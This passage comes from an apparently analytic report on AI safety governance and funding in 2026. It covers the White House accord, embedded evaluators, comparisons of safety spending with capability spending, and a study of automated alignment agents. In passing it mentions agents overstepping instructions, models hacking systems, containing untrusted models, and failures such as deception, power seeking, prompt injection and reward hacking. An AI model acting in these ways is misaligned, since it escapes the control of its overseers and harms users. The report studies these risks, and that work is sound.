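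OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained available, and the company hopes to train more models from the same base. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike agents that overstep their instructions, so safety and commercial interest both favored withholding the model. Withholding a model that customers loved but whose reasoning nobody could monitor would be a harder test.

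### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that under the accord, companies must prevent their models from hacking computer systems or gaining access to them in ways nobody intended.

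That is a control requirement, but the accord does not make meeting it a condition of release. If an auditor finds a fault, the company must fix it but may sell the model in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal duties, although the accord says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both report clean audits that examined different things.

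Two months later, most of this had not yet been done. On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Since June, the government has also had its own voluntary scheme, under which it can examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

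### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the pledge to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator can check safety practices, follow a model through training and question the people who build it. On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

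Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they examine or depending on it financially.

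The companies and the evaluators also argued about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. Companies have real secrets to protect, but details of how a model was trained may be both trade secrets and the best evidence of the model's risks.

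On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish their findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can also tell the public when Anthropic has removed something and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that has less access and does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October.

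METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger than it was during its short visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Its staff can learn things that no test of a finished model would show, and can embarrass a company that breaks its promises. But Anthropic has described only rights to see and to publish, so it would still decide whether to release a model even if METR concluded that nobody understood it well enough.

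### Self-policing and law

Defenders of voluntary rules include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves and has warned that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Amodei defends voluntary practice in more detail, with an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such cases, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Voluntary rules can also change quickly. OpenAI revised its training rules within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

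David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, draws the opposite conclusion from the speed of development, calling the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. He expects serious safety problems soon because only weeks separate generations of models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says self-regulation has consistently failed. She notes that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports in the companies' earlier promises to the Biden administration. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warns that companies can pressure both their own evaluators and those they hire from outside.

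The critics have the better argument on enforcement. Companies sometimes hold back without a law, as in the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, but they can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Amodei himself now wants legislation, because a single company that breaks its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A law could require a safety case and leave a regulator to update the standards for evidence, so the law itself would not have to fix the technical details.

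Amodei's outline of 30 November would set conditions for deployment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones; Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules, and states could set stricter ones.

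Congress has passed no law setting requirements that AI systems must meet before deployment. Federal legislation has largely stalled, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, but the White House may not be receptive, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Florida's attorney general has instead asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards.

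Any such law would need a measure that regulators can check independently. OpenAI's proposal to set capability thresholds partly by perplexity does not yet provide one. Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

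## How spending on this research compares with spending on capabilities

Someone has to fund the research that produces the evidence regulators ask for. Comparisons of this funding with spending on AI capabilities vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### Why published ratios differ

*Safety Research & Resources*, an online compilation rather than a primary source, attributes to Stuart Russell, the lead author of the 2015 research priorities, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on capabilities and spending on safety. It also lists more than $100 billion in company spending on building AGI and about $10 million in public spending on safety research, which give the same ratio. But the $10 million leaves out charities and the companies' own safety teams. The same page puts AI safety funding at 0.0004% of world GDP. With 2024 GDP at about $110 trillion, that would be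 roughly $440 million, which lowers the ratio to about 230 to 1.

In comparisons of safety and capabilities spending, the safety figure may cover philanthropic grants, government programmes, company safety teams or a mix of these. The capabilities figure may cover investment in data centres, AI developers' research budgets or all investment in AI. Campaigners can make safety research look neglected by choosing the smallest safety figure and the largest capabilities figure, and companies can make themselves look responsible by doing the reverse.

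A percentage is easier to compare than a ratio. The safety share is

safety spending / (safety spending + capability spending)

If a company spends $1 million on safety research and $9 million on capability work, its safety share is 10%.

Spending on this research can be meaningfully compared with spending on capabilities only if both amounts cover the same organisations, period and kind of cost, and are either both promised or both paid. Comparing a year of research grants with the cost of new data centres is a mistake. It is like comparing the $1 million a hospital spends each year on infection control with the $500 million it spends on a new building, and concluding that infection control gets 0.2% of the medical budget. The building will last for decades, and the infection-control staff will work in it too.

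### The grants of 2015

The Future of Life Institute described its first grants programme as the first of its kind. It planned to award about $7 million to 37 research teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Almost 300 teams had applied, and the money was to last three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*), which works out to about $2.3 million a year.

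Even for this small programme, it is easy to get the total wrong. The usual headline figure was Elon Musk's donation of $10 million, and Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* describes the whole donation as funding the 37 projects. Using that figure would overstate the awards by more than 40%. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) records that $1,186,000 of the money for the awards came from the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). A researcher who added the Institute's grants to Open Philanthropy's would count that money twice.

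Only part of the $7 million paid for research on transparency, controllability or predictability. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentions one winning project to build a system that explains its decisions to people and another to teach AI to infer people's preferences from their body language. But the programme also covered law, policy and economics, and the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The other 36 teams shared about $5.5 million, an average of roughly $150,000 each. Over three years, that is about $50,000 a year, enough for one junior researcher.

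### Coefficient Giving and other outside funders

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

Grantees may spend committed money over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted models under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together they add about $138 million to total commitments but provide only about $58 million a year. If the whole $1 billion followed the same pattern, grantees would receive about $420 million in the first year. They are also still spending grants from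 2025. A reasonable guess is that Coefficient Giving's grantees can spend between $500 million and $1 billion in 2026.

The total also covers more than research on the three properties. "Security" can mean protecting a model's weights from thieves, and fieldbuilding includes training and recruiting people. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, funds alignment research, which fits well under controllability. Epoch AI's work fits partly under predictability because it helps people forecast what AI will be able to do, but developers can use the same data to plan their next models.

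Other programmes are much smaller or much harder to count:

| Funder or programme | Announced sum | Difficulty in counting it |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | It runs from 2024 to late 2027 |
| UK Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in 2025 | Companies and philanthropists pay part of it |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for AI safety science in 2025 | It is one programme, not a yearly budget |
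| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $20 million for safe learning systems in 2023 | Open Philanthropy shared the cost |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged in October 2025 | The pledge also covers health research |

The OpenAI Foundation's pledge could far exceed every other figure in the table, but its announcement gave no schedule and did not divide the money between health and AI resilience. Counting the whole pledge as one year's safety spending would be a gross overestimate, though leaving it out may make the total too low. The US AI Action Plan gave DARPA a research programme but did not specify its funding.

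*Safety Research & Resources* lists about $100 million for the UK's national AI safety institute, $50 million for Canada's and $10 million for the United States', and gives a starting year for each but no end year. Canada's sum is in Canadian dollars and covers five years, so it is worth about US$7 million a year. Excluding DARPA and the OpenAI Foundation, these government and philanthropic programmes together probably add no more than $200 million a year to Coefficient Giving's funding.

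Some outside funding never appears in public lists. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes private funds run by the philanthropic adviser Longview, including one for frontier AI. Reports on these funds go directly to donors, which lets the funds support confidential projects. *AI safety funder bulletin* is based on Coefficient Giving's public grants and lacks a total for the non-public ones. Coefficient Giving's own total is therefore a better measure of its spending than the sum of its published grants.

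### Data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared their plans over the year:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
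| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

After the first-quarter results, the total was about $725 billion, and by July the upper end had reached $745 billion. Microsoft then cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

Most of this money has already been spent. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending in the first nine months at more than $515 billion. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports $496.7 billion, almost twice as much as in the same months of 2025. The totals probably differ because only some companies include leased equipment in their figures. Outside these four, SpaceX alone plans to invest $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which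 cites a Financial Times report.

Capital investment is a poor measure of capability work, however. Amazon's investment includes warehouses, and the data centres also run search engines, online shops and other companies' software. Much of the AI computing is used to answer customers' questions rather than to train new models. Safety researchers also run their experiments in these data centres. The $730 billion or so is therefore an upper limit on these four companies' capability spending this year, and probably far above the true figure.

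### What Anthropic's filing shows

A developer's research budget is a much closer match for a research grant. Anthropic had to publish some of its finances because it plans to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's computing costs for the first half of 2026, partly with its own estimates:

| Use | Cost, January to June 2026 |
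|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

At that pace, training, research and internal use would cost about $11.9 billion in a year. The actual figure for 2026 will almost certainly be higher. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the third quarter at $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. That quarter may not be typical, because about $5 billion of its computing capacity came through short-term deals, which are unusually expensive.

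According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. These contracts run for years, some until 2045, and Anthropic can cancel some of them. The total is therefore not directly comparable with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has promised for 2026 alone.

The developers' computing bills also overlap with the data-centre investment. Amazon and Google buy chips, and Anthropic then pays them to use the chips. Adding Anthropic's computing bill to Amazon's capital spending would count some of the computing twice.

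### What companies disclose about their own safety work

The published breakdown has no separate line for safety. Anthropic's safety research presumably falls under the line for training, research and internal use, since experiments such as those with the Jacobian lens also need computing. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared resource, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

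Leading developers generally don't publish regular figures for how many staff or how much computing power they devote to safety, and when they do name a share, it can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. The team broke up less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

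That promise was for a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in 2023, so the safety share could shrink as the company's total grew. A company whose computing tripled every year could keep such a promise in full while the safety share fell from 20% to 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two.

Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion on evaluation work with Accenture, reportedly over five years, which would average about $200 million a year. But that money pays for checks on the company, not for research into why models behave as they do.

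### How the denominator changes the result

With these figures, the same safety spending can look tiny or substantial. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026, set against the middle of the four companies' investment plans, give

$1 billion / ($1 billion + $730 billion) ≈ 0.14%

Against Anthropic's training, research and internal use at the pace of the first half, they give

$1 billion / ($1 billion + $11.9 billion) ≈ 7.8%

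The second share is more than 50 times the first, although both use the same figure for safety spending. Neither is a fair estimate for the whole field. The first compares research grants with spending on buildings and chips, much of which is not for research. The second compares grants from a funder that supports work worldwide with the costs of a single company, and leaves out the research budgets of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers.

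The first calculation is still useful for comparing years, as long as the method stays the same. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies' third-quarter spending of $210 billion was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year, a share of 0.07%. By this measure the share roughly doubled in two years, contrary to the common impression that safety funding is falling further behind spending on data centres. Commitments rose sixfold while investment rose about threefold, though the funder's multi-year grants somewhat inflate the later figure.

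### Comparing people

Safety and capability researchers cost about the same to employ, and a data centre costs far more than either, so comparing headcounts avoids one difficulty of comparing spending. But headcounts depend on judgements about whom to include. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* relies on guesses about what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and the writer accepted that some may be too high. A reader also objected that the list of non-technical organisations included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which also have safety or governance teams. The writer agreed to add more of the leading developers.

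If outside funders pay grantees $500 million in 2026, and each full-time researcher costs $400,000 a year including computing and overheads, the money would support roughly 1,250 people. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express, after growing by about 170% in a year, which implies that it added around 3,300 people. Many of them sell software or keep the servers running, and some work on safety. A fair comparison would count only researchers and engineers on both sides, but the headcount in the filing does not allow that.

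### Comparing papers

Publications are easier to count than money because their titles are public. The best-known estimate comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University. Its *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety makes up only 2% of AI research, with about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety articles per year more than quadrupled over that period. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* gives a higher share for American authors, 5% of 172,621 papers published between 2017 and 2021.

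The result depends on the definition of safety research. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*, researchers have no widely accepted definition, so the group made its own, which is broad. The clusters of safety research it found include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which are very important but mostly fall outside work on controlling or predicting advanced AI. Even with these topics included, the total came to only 2%.

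*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a newer count, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from their titles and abstracts. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with that year's NeurIPS papers still to come). Over the whole period it was 4.2%.

These results are compatible with the 2% estimate, even though their definition of safety leaves out fairness and much ordinary work on reliability. The Observatory counted AI articles of every kind, including many that apply existing methods to fields such as medicine or farming, and its data ended in 2022. The conferences select papers on the methods themselves, and interest in safety there has grown quickly since 2023. A language model's classification will contain errors, particularly near the boundary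 between safety and reliability, but errors alone are very unlikely to explain the difference between nine papers and 999.

The conference data also show roughly how safety research is divided among the three properties. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 (28%) are about interpretability. Another 829 (36%) concern controllability, covering training models to behave as intended, safeguards, scalable oversight, or the containment of untrusted models. Only 63 (3%) are about evaluating dangerous capabilities or forecasting. Much of the remaining third deals with attacks on models and defences against them, which could count towards controllability or predictability. The small share for prediction matches its low place in the research agendas, although some work on predicting errors was probably put in the separate class for reliability.

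Paper counts are a poor measure of spending, however, because a paper by one student counts as much as a paper on a model that cost $100 million to train. AI control, the containment of untrusted models, accounts for just nine of the 2,328 papers, yet Redwood Research, which helped to found the field, is expected to receive more than $70 million. Much safety research also appears only in reports and blog posts, and developers keep many of their most valuable capability methods secret.

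Company publications are also hard to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. This method can show what the companies choose to publish about, but a company that published all its safety work and none of its capability work would score 100%, regardless of what it spent on each.

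Adding up the grants of specialised safety funders leaves out the salaries and computing behind much of the field's published work. In the conference count, only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available had a detectable link to the safety organisations and funders on the researchers' list. Their method missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but most of the other papers must come from elsewhere, mainly universities and companies.

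### A range for 2026

A fair estimate would divide all safety research, inside and outside companies, by all AI research and development. Nobody has published the figures this requires, but assumptions can show which of them matter. Suppose the leading developers together spend between five and ten times as much as Anthropic on research and development, or roughly $60 billion to $120 billion in 2026, including their own safety research. Suppose also that outside funders pay for $1 billion of safety research. The table shows the safety share for different amounts of safety research within companies:

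| Part of company research spent on safety | Total company research of $60 billion | Total company research of $120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 10.7% |

Doubling the companies' total research budget lowers the result by less than one percentage point. Raising the share they spend on safety from 1% to 10% increases the result by about nine points. Outside funding matters most when companies spend little on safety. If only $500 million of it reaches researchers this year, the lowest figure in the table falls from 1.8% to 1.4%.

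On these assumptions, the safety share of AI research spending in 2026 is between about 1.5% and 12%. If money followed the same pattern as conference papers, about two-thirds of that, or 1% to 8% of AI research spending, would go to work that clearly concerns transparency, controllability or predictability. The same safety research would equal 0.15% to 1.8% of the four companies' capital spending. These ranges are wide mostly because of the assumed 1% to 10%, which is a guess about the companies.

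The most important missing figure is therefore how much computing and staff time the leading developers spend on safety research. At the pace of the first half of 2026, 1% of the computing that Anthropic alone uses for training, research and internal purposes would be worth about $120 million a year, and 10% would be worth $1.2 billion. The larger sum is about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year to all its grantees in AI safety and security.

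## How much should be spent on this research

The 2017 Asilomar principles call for "commensurate" resources but give no figure. Since 2023, scientists, a company and an economist have proposed figures, as shares of research budgets, computing power or national income. A higher percentage doesn't always mean more research, because the percentages are of different totals.

### One third of research budgets

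*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) sets the best-known target. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper describes a third as "comparable to" capability funding, which is only loosely true, since safety would get half as much as capabilities if the rest went to capability work.

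Bengio and colleagues argue that companies cannot solve problems such as oversight and interpretability simply by training bigger models. They say these problems may need breakthroughs and that few people work on them, estimating that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The target also covers work on bias and on the values of different populations, so a company could meet part of it without studying transparency, controllability or predictability.

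A 2023 statement by Chinese and Western scientists also calls on developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It calls on governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

If the leading developers spend $60 billion to $120 billion on research and development in 2026, as assumed above, a third of that would be $20 billion to $40 billion. That is at least 20 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

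### Shares of computing

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting organisation, proposes legal minimums for how companies use their computing power. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability work. These are shares of all a company's computing. Of the computing used for research, safety would get 83%, five times as much as capability work.

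Companies could get more computing for safety research by taking it from customer service or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these options in an economic model of a company that starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If the company moves 10 percentage points from customers to safety, customers get less service but new capabilities arrive on time. If it moves them from capability research instead, capability progress slows by about 11%, because the model assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing used for it, and √(40/50) ≈ 0.89.

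Slower progress gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research will eventually free up. The cheaper source of money depends mainly on how much of that freed computing customers could use. If a company already uses most of its computing for research, cutting research causes little delay. Gan finds this holds for one leading developer, which spends at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. The model's estimates of catastrophe come from assumed scenarios, so it is more useful for comparing sources of money than for deciding how much to spend in total.

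A fixed share may also be the wrong kind of target. The think tank IFP proposes giving companies incentives to move resources from risky automated AI research to safety research or wider use of existing AI, but only once the automated research passes a set danger threshold. This avoids diverting resources to address a danger that never appears, but it depends on measuring the danger in time, and safety research that starts at the threshold may finish too late.

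### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged 20% of the company's secured computing over four years, which could mean very different amounts. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year, it could give the work 20 units a year, for a total of 80, or 5 units a year, for a total of 20. It could also provide most of the computing in the fourth year. One person familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained which reading was right.

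The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. Six people familiar with it said it never received close to 20%, however the promise was interpreted. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The company had promised the computing to the problem, not only to this team, and expected other teams to contribute, so in principle it could have counted their work toward the 20%. But it published no figures showing whether it kept the promise.

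In August 2026 OpenAI gave a similar percentage for new safety monitoring, which adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is a running cost. It may prevent a great deal of harm, but it doesn't fund research and shouldn't count towards a research target.

### Jones's economic model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from what people will pay to avoid dying. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people can consume all their income now or spend part of it to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in reduced risk as it would be in consumption. At that point

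s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the remaining risk. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is roughly 180. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8%.

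In the full model, spending can remove only part of the risk, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter. The recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, and the recommendation was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations but zero in 33%. These figures give no weight to future generations. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

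However, the 15.8% figure fails a simple check. In the main case, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, this is worth about $33,000 to each person, but spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. The model appears to mix up its units, counting only one year of reduced consumption although the spending lasts ten. If the spending behind the 1.8% figure also lasts ten years, that figure has the same problem and would fall to about 0.18% a year. The simulated averages are probably too high as well.

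With all ten years counted, the main case justifies no spending at all. The first 1% of a year's consumption, $560 per person, would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth only $345. But the main case also assumes that research is extremely expensive for what it achieves. This table keeps Jones's other inputs, counts the cost of all ten years and varies only that assumption:

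| Cost of halving the avoidable risk | Best yearly spending for ten years |
|---|---|
| 100% of one year's income | nothing |
| 20% | 2.0% of income |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% |

The right amount to spend therefore depends on how effective the research is. Less spending is justified at both extremes, because very weak research isn't worth funding and very effective research solves the problem with little money. Even the last row would mean about $25 billion a year for the United States alone, far more than outside funders now spend.

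How much to spend also depends on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk, the corrected calculation favours spending about 8% of income a year, even if halving the avoidable risk would cost a full year's income. However, nobody has measured how much of the risk a billion dollars of research would remove.

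### Too few researchers, and falling returns

The field could not absorb the one-third target immediately. At $400,000 per researcher, including computing, $20 billion to $40 billion would pay for 50,000 to 100,000 people. Far fewer people than that work in safety research, so a funder who tried to spend the money next year would have to support many weak projects.

Money for safety research can buy computing as well as hire people. The Superalignment team had researchers and ideas but too few chips. Companies can also move staff from capability work, since both kinds of research involve training and testing neural networks. These people would still need time to learn which safety problems matter, and experienced researchers to guide them, which is a good reason to raise the share given to safety research in steps. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum for safety research that starts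 at about 5% of computing and rises to 25% only if the first stage works.

Even with enough researchers, more money might go to weaker projects because the best ones may already have funding. Falling returns are a reason to stop at some point, but they don't show that funders have reached that point. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the problems have received comparatively little work, which suggests that good projects remain. Returns may also not fall smoothly. Ten failed attempts to find hidden objectives might reduce the risk very little before an eleventh reduces it a great deal. Funders can limit waste by paying for several approaches and dropping those that fail practical tests, as Google DeepMind did when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

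Delaying safety research also has a downside. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early protects people through all the later, more dangerous stages, so companies should spend a larger share of the safety budget at the start. This favours funding research before anyone is sure of its returns, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending.

### Research that also speeds up capabilities

Spending on safety research may also make AI more capable. The safetywashing study found that some safety benchmarks largely measure general ability, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work.

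Where the money comes from matters more than the size of this side effect. Suppose every $10 of safety research advances capabilities as much as $2 of capability research would. If a company moves $10 from capability work to safety, capability work loses $10 and gains the equivalent of $2, so it still slows down. If a charity gives $10 of new money to safety, capabilities advance as if someone had spent an extra $2 on them. The objection is therefore stronger against new grants than against a rule that makes companies shift existing budgets to safety.

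The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing they count as safety research. A company that secretly used that computing for capability work would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could check for publication without judging what counts as safety. But competitors and foreign governments would get any capability advances for free. Companies might also avoid using their best models in these experiments for fear of revealing secrets, which would make the research less relevant to the systems people worry about.

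### Access to frontier models

Outside researchers often cannot buy what they need most, which is access to the models. University researchers cannot examine the internal computation of Claude or GPT-6 Astra without the models' weights, and no grant, however large, provides those. Bengio and colleagues therefore want regulators to require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of development, including the ability to inspect and retrain models.

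Grants still pay for a lot of useful work. Researchers can develop methods on models with public weights, and companies could test the best ones on their own systems. The leading developers also don't control all the computing. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced of them together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Questions about a particular frontier model, however, require access to it, so before funding such a project, a grant-maker should ask whether the developer has agreed to give the researchers access and let them publish what they find.

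### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems that do research could make some of this work much cheaper. Anthropic published several studies of such systems in 2026. One of them, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), introduced an agent that retrains models to reduce safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, gave the most detailed comparison with people.

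They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to correct in small models:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw its score. They could read one another's results and try again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

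The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. For two benchmarks,

score = √(first share × second share)

A method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score 40%, while one that closed 80% of one and none of the other would score zero. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they improved results on models up to 4.7 times larger.

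Twenty-eight human researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of work in technical AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, it scored 82%, while the human ideas averaged 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

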